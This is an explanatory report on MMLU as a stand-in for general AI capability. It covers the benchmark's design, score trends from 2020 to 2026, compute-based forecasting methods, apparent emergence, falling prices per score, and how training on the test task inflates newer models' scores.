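# MMLU as a proxy for general capability in scaling and forecasting studies

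## What is MMLU, and why did analysts adopt it?

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test in September 2020. For about the next four years, it was the score researchers used most often when they wanted one number for how capable a model is. They plotted it against training computation, release dates and prices, and used it to compare models that anyone can download with models that companies keep private.

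General capability, meaning how well a model does across the whole range of intellectual tasks, cannot be measured directly. Analysts used MMLU scores as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for it.

### The questions and the scoring

Models overtook human performance on GLUE, a suite of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Both mostly tested linguistic skill. But pretraining, in which models learn to predict text from web pages, books and Wikipedia, had exposed them to a great deal of specialised knowledge that few tests covered. To test this knowledge, graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. Some subjects appear at more than one level, such as High School Psychology and Professional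 Psychology.

One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the choices 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends will pick 75. A harder question, from Professional Medicine, describes a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged vessel explains it.

MMLU contains 15,908 questions. Reported scores normally come from the test split of 14,079 questions, which has at least 100 in every subject. Developers can use a validation split of 1,540 questions to choose settings, and five more questions per subject serve as worked examples.

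The usual procedure is called five-shot, after those worked examples. The prompt names the subject, gives five questions with their answers, then adds the new question and ends at the word "Answer". In the original procedure, the evaluator checks the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model does not have to write anything. A zero-shot test leaves out the worked examples, and this alone changes the score. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9% with five examples and about 37.7% with none.

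The final score is the percentage of correct answers, but evaluators average it in two ways. If every question counts equally, a subject with 100 questions carries 0.7% of the total. If evaluators average the accuracies of the 57 subjects instead, the same subject carries 1.8%. The two figures are usually close, but a difference of a fraction of a point between published scores may come entirely from the averaging method.

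### Scores from 2020 to 2026

When MMLU came out, most models scored near chance. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes, listed as 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The three smaller models scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. Only the largest scored clearly above chance, and its results were uneven, with 69% in US Foreign Policy and 26% in College Chemistry. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, averaged 34.5%.

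DeepMind published the next two landmark scores, both averaged over subjects. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported Gopher's score, and three months later *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported Chinchilla's. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then reported a score 11 points above the previous best, which was 75.2% by Google's Flan-PaLM. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reported 90%.

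| Date | Model | MMLU score | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 43.9% | five-shot |
| December 2021 | Gopher (280 billion) | 60.0% | five-shot |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla (70 billion) | 67.6% | five-shot |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (size undisclosed) | 86.4% | five-shot |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (size undisclosed) | 90.0% | 32 sampled chains of reasoning per question |
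| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | about 88% | varied by developer |

Google tested Gemini Ultra differently from the models in the rows above it. It had the model write out its reasoning many times for each question and looked for agreement among the attempts, so the 3.6-point gap between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra reflects differences in both the models and the testing procedures. The overall trend is still clear, with leading scores rising by more than 42 points in the thirty months to March 2023 and by only a few points after that.

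The leading systems have stayed near the top since, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* places them at or above the human-expert baseline of 89.8%. The report still describes MMLU as widely cited, although its chart of language understanding shows a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Laboratories still use MMLU but no longer feature it in their headline results. According to MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, OpenAI used it to test how well GPT-5, released in August 2025, understands different languages. OpenAI's launch page for a 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads instead with scores of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3.

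### Why analysts chose it

Analysts adopted MMLU mainly because nearly every developer published a score for it. Someone who wants to compare a hundred models can seldom run them all, and has to rely on published scores. *Gemini* described MMLU as a "defacto measure of progress" since its release in 2020. Developers reported it even for models too small to do well on it. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023), a report on a model with three billion parameters, lists five-shot MMLU scores of 28.1% for its own model and 26.0% to 27.1% for four competitors.

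Analysts could also get MMLU scores for downloadable models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models. The leaderboard ran MMLU and a handful of other tests on each model with the same prompts and code, so analysts could compare models from many developers knowing that differences in procedure had not caused the differences in scores. It did not cover closed models, and for those analysts generally relied on the developers' own figures.

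MMLU's breadth was another reason to adopt it. An average over 57 subjects depends less on the quirks of one topic, or of one developer's training data, than a test of arithmetic or reading comprehension does. The large number of questions also keeps chance variation small. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error (the typical amount a score varies by chance with the choice of questions) is about 0.4 points over the whole test split, against nearly 5 points over a single subject of 100 questions. But the questions are all multiple choice, a format Hendrycks and colleagues chose partly because free-form writing is hard to grade. MMLU therefore doesn't test whether a model can write an essay, build a working program or carry out a job that takes all day.

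Finally, fitting a trend requires scores from several generations of models on the same test, and few tests besides MMLU offered that. GLUE and SuperGLUE had each been useful for roughly a year, whereas GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and GPT-4 could all be compared on MMLU, with wide gaps between their scores.

### Training compute, model families and the S-shaped curve

The most common chart of this kind has MMLU on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal one. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. Many developers do not publish it, so analysts estimate it:

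C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or word fragments. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

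The estimate is rough. For Gopher it gives 5.0 × 10²³, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.76 × 10²³. This 14% difference is barely visible on the logarithmic axis that analysts use, where each step is a factor of ten. Secrecy is a bigger problem. OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so any chart that includes GPT-4 relies on an outsider's guess of its compute.

The number of parameters is easier to find than training compute but is a worse guide. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as many tokens, so the two used nearly equal compute, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same formula for compute, gives about 20 tokens per parameter as the best ratio for a fixed training budget. It also says that some developers deliberately go far past that ratio to get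 a small model that is cheap to run. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ many times over in compute.

Chinchilla's lead over Gopher also shows why it matters which models analysts plot on the same chart. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share one training recipe. DeepMind trained the Gopher family, which includes models of 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, on the same data and for the same number of tokens, so a difference in score between two members is due to scale. The recipe changed between Gopher and Chinchilla, and compute cannot explain the gap in their scores.

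Over a wide enough range of compute, accuracy on a test like MMLU tends to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near the floor, steep in the middle and flat again near the ceiling. The lower bend was already visible in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, plotted MMLU against training compute for GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and their smaller relatives. Models with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, and those with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored far above chance. Analysts write the curve as

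score = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the logarithm of compute, f the floor, c the ceiling, m the midpoint and k the steepness. Some invented numbers show what it implies. Take a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95% and a steepness of 2 for each tenfold increase in compute. A model at the midpoint scores 60%. Ten times the compute adds 27 points, the next factor of ten adds 7, and the one after that adds 1. The same improvement on the horizontal axis can look like a leap or like nothing at all, depending on where a model starts.

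### What a proxy for general capability has to do

A score can stand in for general capability if it rises when capability rises and for no other reason, if it separates the models being compared, and if evaluators measure it the same way for every model.

Early evidence that MMLU scores rise with capability is good for the average but less consistent for individual subjects. Gopher was tested on 152 tasks, including all 57 MMLU subjects, and improved on smaller models in its family on 136 of them. The gains were large in medicine, the sciences and the humanities but small in mathematics and logic, and Gopher did worse than one of the smaller models on MMLU's High School Mathematics section. A rising MMLU average in that generation therefore mostly meant that models knew more, and to a lesser extent that they reasoned better.

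MMLU is poor at separating models near the bottom or top of its range. The GPT-3 versions with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9% and 26.0%, although accuracy on SuperGLUE and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose much more steadily with size. MMLU also fails to register progress near its ceiling, which is somewhat below 100% because some of its answer keys are wrong.

Measuring models uniformly with MMLU depends partly on testers following the same procedure. Stanford HAI puts MMLU's sensitivity to prompt wording at around 4% to 5%, and including worked examples raised GPT-3's score by about six points. These effects are negligible compared with the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but larger than most of the differences between leading models since 2023. A ranking of those models based on developers' own figures may therefore reflect the testing procedure as much as the models.

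The last condition is the hardest to check, because a developer can raise the score with training data that resembles the test. The original paper contains a similar case. UnifiedQA is a set of models that researchers had trained further on other question-answering datasets. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9% and beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smallest, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%, more than three points above a version of GPT-3 about two hundred times its size. The smaller model is very unlikely to have been more capable in general, but it had been trained more on answering questions.

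## How well does training compute predict MMLU scores?

Training compute predicts average MMLU scores fairly well over about a tenfold increase in compute if the smaller models already score clearly above chance, but it predicts very little if they are still guessing. The main test of this is David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

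### Owen's method

Owen used MMLU and BIG-Bench results from 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, and the results included those on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of its harder tasks.

He did not plot scores against raw compute. He first estimated each model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. The standard formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their work on Chinchilla, is

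L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss that no amount of scale removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Owen then restated the loss as scaled compute, meaning the compute a model would need to reach that loss with the best possible split between parameters and tokens. A model with too many parameters for its data gets a lower figure than the compute it actually used. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) give these values for three familiar models:

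| Model | Compute (6ND) | Estimated loss | Scaled compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.002 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.993 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.937 | 4.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |

Gopher and Chinchilla used almost the same raw compute, but Chinchilla's scaled compute is nearly four times Gopher's, which fits its higher MMLU score. Scaled compute does not explain the gap between GPT-3 and Gopher, which are close on that measure but 16 points apart on MMLU. The formula uses only model size and dataset size, so it does not account for differences in the quality of the training text or in the training method.

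Next, Owen fitted a sigmoid linking loss to benchmark score. He had only tens of data points per task, so he used curves with few parameters. To test the fits, he held out the models with the lowest loss, fitted the curve to the rest, and measured how far its predictions were from the held-out models' scores.

### What the tests found

The mean absolute error was 6 percentage points for a tenfold extrapolation in compute, and larger for longer extrapolations. Epoch AI's summary reports this as a single figure for aggregate performance, illustrated with both BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, so it is not an error rate for MMLU alone. A tenfold increase in compute can add almost 30 points on the steep part of the curve, so a forecast with an error of 6 points is still useful. Such a forecast would be useless for ranking the leading models of 2024, which were within a point or so of each other.

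The single-task results are all for BIG-Bench. Owen could predict performance on more than half of the tasks with an error below 10%, and the fits beat both chance and a simple per-task average. But some tasks had much larger errors, particularly those scored by multiple choice. This is a reason to distrust forecasts for a single MMLU subject, although Owen did not test any individually. The study's best-known projection, that performance would pass a human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, is also for BIG-Bench.

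### A worked extrapolation

Suppose one model used 10²³ FLOP and scored 40%, and a second used 3.2 × 10²³ and scored 55%. An analyst wants to predict the score at 3.2 × 10²⁴, ten times the compute of the second model. Take a floor f of 25% and a ceiling c of 95%. The transformation

z = ln((score − f) / (c − score))

turns the sigmoid into a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The first model has z = ln(15/55) = −1.30 and the second has z = ln(30/40) = −0.29. Half a factor of ten, on the logarithmic scale, has therefore added 1.01. A full factor of ten adds 2.02, which takes z to about 1.74, and converting back gives a predicted score of 84.5%.

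Small changes in the inputs change the prediction only moderately. If the second model had scored 57%, perhaps because of a better prompt, the prediction would be 87%. With a ceiling of 90% instead of 95%, it would be 82%. Errors of about 3 points can arise even when the sigmoid is the right shape, so one might expect an average error of about 6 points, as Owen found, for real models with different recipes.

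Extrapolations from weak models are sensitive to small measurement errors. On the same curve, models with 3.2 × 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP score 25.9% and 27.4%. Extrapolating from those two scores to 10²³ FLOP gives the right answer, about 40%. But a half-point error in the weaker model's measured score changes the prediction to 32% if the score is too high, or 65% if it is too low. Errors of this size are ordinary, since half a point is not much more than the standard error of an MMLU score.

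### Apparent emergence on MMLU

Real models were in this position in 2022. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They counted MMLU as an example because their chart of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla showed the lower bend.

The chart cannot show how suddenly scores rose above chance, because the models are too far apart in compute. The largest GPT-3 model used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 13 times as much as the next largest, a 13-billion-parameter model that used 2.3 × 10²². In the Gopher family, the corresponding gap is a factor of about 38. With gaps this large, a smooth sigmoid could look the same on the chart as a sudden jump. Owen makes the related point that earlier studies of a few models found scaling unpredictable where a longer series shows a partly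 predictable trend.

Scores that stay flat near chance have misled people before. On a test called Word in Context, GPT-3 scored at chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the cause. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later rose above chance when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without the architectural change GPT-3's developers had proposed.

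Models can also improve while their accuracy stays flat. Wei and colleagues checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that loss on the correct answers fell with scale even among models whose accuracy was near zero or chance. They cautioned that the falling loss could not be used to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply. Better training data or fine-tuning on similar questions can lower that scale.

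### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

If loss improves smoothly, it ought to be possible to predict accuracy from it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where the link breaks. They followed individual questions through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score:

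1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. The evaluator discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
3. The evaluator marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability, and wrong otherwise.

The first quantity depends only on the correct answer, while the other two also depend on the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If nearly all of it goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly, even though the probability of the correct option is still 0.4.

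Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on about a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks, treating each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. For every question, they calculated how strongly the model's result correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions they use as an example, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Only about 40% did after the evaluator's rescaling, and marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. They report similar patterns on the other benchmarks.

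Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not simply cancel out when averaged over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer. They also found that using the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore the lost correlation.

This is consistent with Owen's fits, because the share of questions on which the correct option ranks first can still rise steadily with compute. An analyst can fit a curve to that share directly, but can't calculate it from the average probability of the correct answer. The largest models in the study had 13 billion parameters, the size at which GPT-3 still scored near chance on MMLU, so for MMLU the results mostly concern the lower bend of the curve.

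### Model ladders

A developer planning a large training run can predict its MMLU score better than an outside analyst can, because the developer can train small models on the same recipe. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 such models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the standard 20 tokens per parameter. They used these to predict the scores of two much larger OLMo 2 models with the same data mixture, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. Training all 16 small models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two large models together.

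The prediction has two steps. The first estimates the task loss, the model's loss on the text of the correct answers divided by their length in bytes. This step uses the same formula as before, with constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The second converts task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training), plus an artificial point where zero loss gives perfect accuracy.

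For MMLU, the method predicted 48.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 49.0%, and 51.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 51.6%. Both errors were under 1 point, even though the two models used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run. Predictions for the other seven tasks were less accurate, with errors of up to 11 points, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. Tasks whose results fluctuated more between checkpoints tended to have larger errors.

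Predictions are much less accurate without the intermediate step. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, the average error was above 30 points. Using a loss that takes the wrong answers into account also made their MMLU predictions much worse, with errors of 18% and 20% of the actual scores, although the analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues might seem to recommend such a loss.

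But Bhagia and colleagues scored MMLU with ranked classification, a format developers don't normally use for the scores they publish. The four options are never shown together. Instead, the evaluator measures the model's loss on the text of each option separately and counts the one with the lowest loss as its answer. In the standard format, where the model answers with a letter from A to D, every ladder model scored at chance. Models acquire that skill only at several billion parameters, whereas ranked classification scores improve across a wide range of sizes. Some of the apparent emergence on MMLU therefore comes from models learning to answer with letters, and a ladder of small models can't be used to predict when that will happen.

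### How far the relation carries over

The ladder worked within one recipe. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined whether such relations hold more widely, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task performance to loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it was too noisy for a clear trend, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

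They then compared ten tasks that two separate studies had both used. MMLU scores rose as loss fell in both studies, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed so much that a curve fitted in one could not have been used in the other. MMLU was still more consistent than CommonsenseQA, which followed a clean trend in one study and changed direction in the other.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the result. Models trained on two different datasets followed the same curve on HellaSwag when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but one dataset looked much better than the other when loss was measured on code. Lourie and colleagues conclude that investigators need to check that a predictable relation holds in their own setting before relying on it, though they say better methods may make such relations more dependable.

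*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) draws on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the model's size, architecture or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) changes. That would explain both the ladder's success on MMLU and the trouble with charts that mix developers, since each developer uses its own data. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. A developer can use that stage to raise a model's MMLU score without changing its pretraining loss.

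### Errors on the compute axis

All of these methods require knowing how much compute a model used. For closed models, analysts can only guess this figure, and recent disclosures by Anthropic suggest that the guesses can be far off.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the same limit that day in the article on loss and added that many of the models used "considerably less". *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage.

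In the comments there, Vladimir Nesov reworked an earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models, supposing that the true figure was a quarter of that. He also had to guess again at the number of chips, how efficiently they ran and the precision of the arithmetic. Chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second at the lower of the two precisions he considered, so an outsider who knows the hardware and the training time can still be wrong about the compute by a factor of two.

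In the worked extrapolation above, a fourfold overestimate of the new model's compute would raise the predicted score from 69% to 84.5%. At 10²⁶ FLOP, where the curve is nearly flat, the same error changes the prediction by less than 1.5 points. The 2026 Claude models are in that flat region, so the disclosure barely changes their MMLU forecasts. It should make analysts more careful with closed models from 2023 and 2024, because they estimated those models' compute in similar ways and used their scores to fit the upper part of the curve.

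If analysts overestimated every model's training compute by the same factor, the fitted curve would shift sideways and its predictions would stay the same. But if their estimates are accurate for weaker open models and too high for stronger closed ones, the closed models seem to have needed more compute for their scores than they did. The fitted curve is then too shallow, and its forecasts are too low.

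The prediction also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU AI Act was drafted, so leaving out the rest made little difference. Developers now use substantial compute for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data. They also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can score well on MMLU with a small compute total because that total excludes the larger model's training.

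## Do higher scores at the same compute, size or price show real progress?

Higher scores at the same compute, size or price reflect some real progress, but the gains in score tend to be larger than the gains in capability. Between 2022 and 2025, the price of a given MMLU score fell so far that better preparation for the test can explain only a small part of the drop. But when researchers compared 56 open models at equal compute, training on multiple-choice questions accounted for nearly all of the newer models' lead.

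### Holding the score fixed

Analysts can fix a score, such as 60% on MMLU, rather than the compute, and record the smallest model, least compute or lowest price needed to reach it at each date. If the requirement falls, developers have found more efficient ways to get that score. This method avoids comparing gains made at different points on the S-shaped curve.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) applies the method to model size, with a threshold of 60%. Its series starts in 2022 with Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters), continues through LLaMA-65B, Llama 2 34B and Mistral 7B, and ends in 2024 with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), a 142-fold reduction in two years.

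But the series starts from the wrong model. Stanford HAI describes PaLM as the smallest model above 60% in 2022, although Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6% in March of that year. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction in size is still large, at about 18-fold.

A small model costs less to run than a large one, and developers' prices reflect this, but it may not be cheap to train.

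### The price of a given score

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 64.8% on MMLU and cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. By October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B matched that score for $0.07, a more than 280-fold reduction, according to the summary page of Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025*. The page gives the period as approximately 18 months, but the two dates are nearly two years apart. The price therefore fell roughly 20-fold a year, about half the rate that 18 months would imply.

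In 2025, Epoch AI published a more detailed analysis covering MMLU and five other measures of performance. For each model, it averaged the prices of input and output tokens, giving input three times the weight. Among the models that reached a given score, it kept each one that was cheaper than all those released before it. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. The table gives the first and last prices for each of the five MMLU thresholds, with annual rates of price change calculated from Epoch AI's fitted lines.

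| MMLU threshold | First model and price | Last model and price | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.9% | GPT-3, November 2021, $60.00 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024, $0.07 | 12-fold |
| 64.8% | GPT-3.5, November 2022, $20.00 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024, $0.07 | 16-fold |
| 68% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023, $2.00 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024, $0.07 | 9-fold |
| 86% | GPT-4, March 2023, $37.50 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025, $0.18 | 16-fold |
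| 87% | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, $15.00 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025, $0.18 | 36-fold |

The rates depend heavily on where each series starts. The 64.8% and 68% series end with the same model at the same price, but only the first includes the drop from $20 to $2 when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each line is based on five to nine prices, so the rates are rough. All five rates are below the median for the six measures, which was 50-fold a year (range 9-fold to 900-fold).

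Prices also change for reasons unrelated to how efficiently developers build models. Epoch AI mentions cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as possible causes, but found no clear evidence about margins. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, a post on LessWrong, compared the lowest price at each MMLU level across all models with the lowest price among openly licensed models. The open models' prices fell less, and more evenly. The post suggests that cheap open models may have forced sellers of closed models to cut their prices. If so, part of the overall fall reflects competition.

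The price of reaching an old score can fall even when the best models aren't getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found rapid price declines at fixed levels of performance, but noted that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write long chains of intermediate steps, so their price per token understates what they cost to use.

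A model that scores 65% in 2024 may not be as capable as one that scored 65% in 2022. Epoch AI warns that developers may use their knowledge of a benchmark to guide training, and that this seems to have become more common since 2024.

### Newer models' lead at equal compute

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much training on the test task raises scores. The term covers any use of knowledge about a test in training, short of training on the test questions themselves. The developers of Qwen 1.5, for example, mixed instruction data (sample requests with answers) into pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.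 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that they make comparisons between models misleading.

They tested 56 base models, which developers have pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention these practices around then. They then fitted the equation

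A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + error

where A is accuracy, r is the 25% expected from guessing, and C is pretraining compute. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes the point c, and then rises in a straight line with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

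Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models, old and new, on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of benchmarks other than MMLU. Afterwards the newer models trailed the older ones by 0.5 points on MMLU, a difference that is not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, probably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material. Some older models went from chance to more than ten points above it.

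The models' scores still differed widely after fine-tuning, so it had not simply pushed them all towards the same score. The equation also explained 99% of the variation in scores, up from 94%. The fine-tuning settings did not favour older models either. When the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates (which set how far each training step changes a model) and left the older models' rates alone, the newer models led by only 0.5 points.

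The result doesn't depend much on the cutoff date either. With a cutoff two months earlier or later, the lead was 7.4 or 5.6 points before fine-tuning, and the gap was at most 1.4 points afterwards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also divided the models by language. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by about 9 points, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of that lead too.

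### Recreating the lead

If practice on the test task produced the lead, giving older models that practice should create a similar one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues copied each older model that had at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOP of pretraining compute and fine-tuned the copies on the multiple-choice questions. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU. When both the copies and the originals then received further fine-tuning, the gap shrank to 0.6 points. In the 2024 version of the paper, they had instead fine-tuned a random half of the older models, which produced a lead of 9.2 points.

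The researchers also changed the format of the tests. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use cloze evaluation, which scores the text of each option separately, much like Bhagia and colleagues' ranked classification. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

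The reverse change, to cloze evaluation, reduced the newer models' lead on MMLU itself to under one point. So the newer models were better at using what they knew to pick the right letter, but they did not know noticeably more of MMLU's subject matter than older models with the same compute.

| Comparison | Lead before equal fine-tuning (points) | Gap afterwards, in either direction (points) |
|---|---|---|
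| Newer and older base models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older chat models, MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned copies and original older models, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older base models, ARC in MMLU's format | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older base models, HellaSwag in MMLU's format | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| Newer and older base models, MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Newer models kept a statistically significant lead only on MMLU-Pro. Its questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four, so fine-tuning may have been less relevant practice for it. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro down to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 after fine-tuning and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the remaining 1.6 points may be real improvement.

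Unequal practice also distorts comparisons between model families. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing. Afterward, all three families followed almost the same trend. The adjustment moved the 56 models an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16.

### What happened to emergence

The same practice lowers the compute at which MMLU scores first rise above chance. Without fine-tuning, the older models' scores began to rise at around 10²² FLOP, roughly the compute of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to that of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%.

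This is consistent with the ladder experiment by Bhagia and colleagues. Much of the apparent emergence on MMLU came from models learning to answer with letters, a narrow skill that small models can learn with little compute. The sudden rise remained after switching to the Brier score, which gives partial credit.

### Is it contamination?

Contamination means that the test questions were in the training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. A model can be trained on the test task without seeing any of those questions. Developers can try to filter MMLU's questions out of their data, but that would not remove a hundred thousand other multiple-choice questions.

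The experiments suggest that contamination was not the main cause of the newer models' lead. A model that had memorised MMLU's answers should also do well in cloze format, but the lead disappeared in that format. Newer models may have memorised only the answer letters, which would not help in cloze format, but that would not explain why older models caught up after training on questions from other tests.

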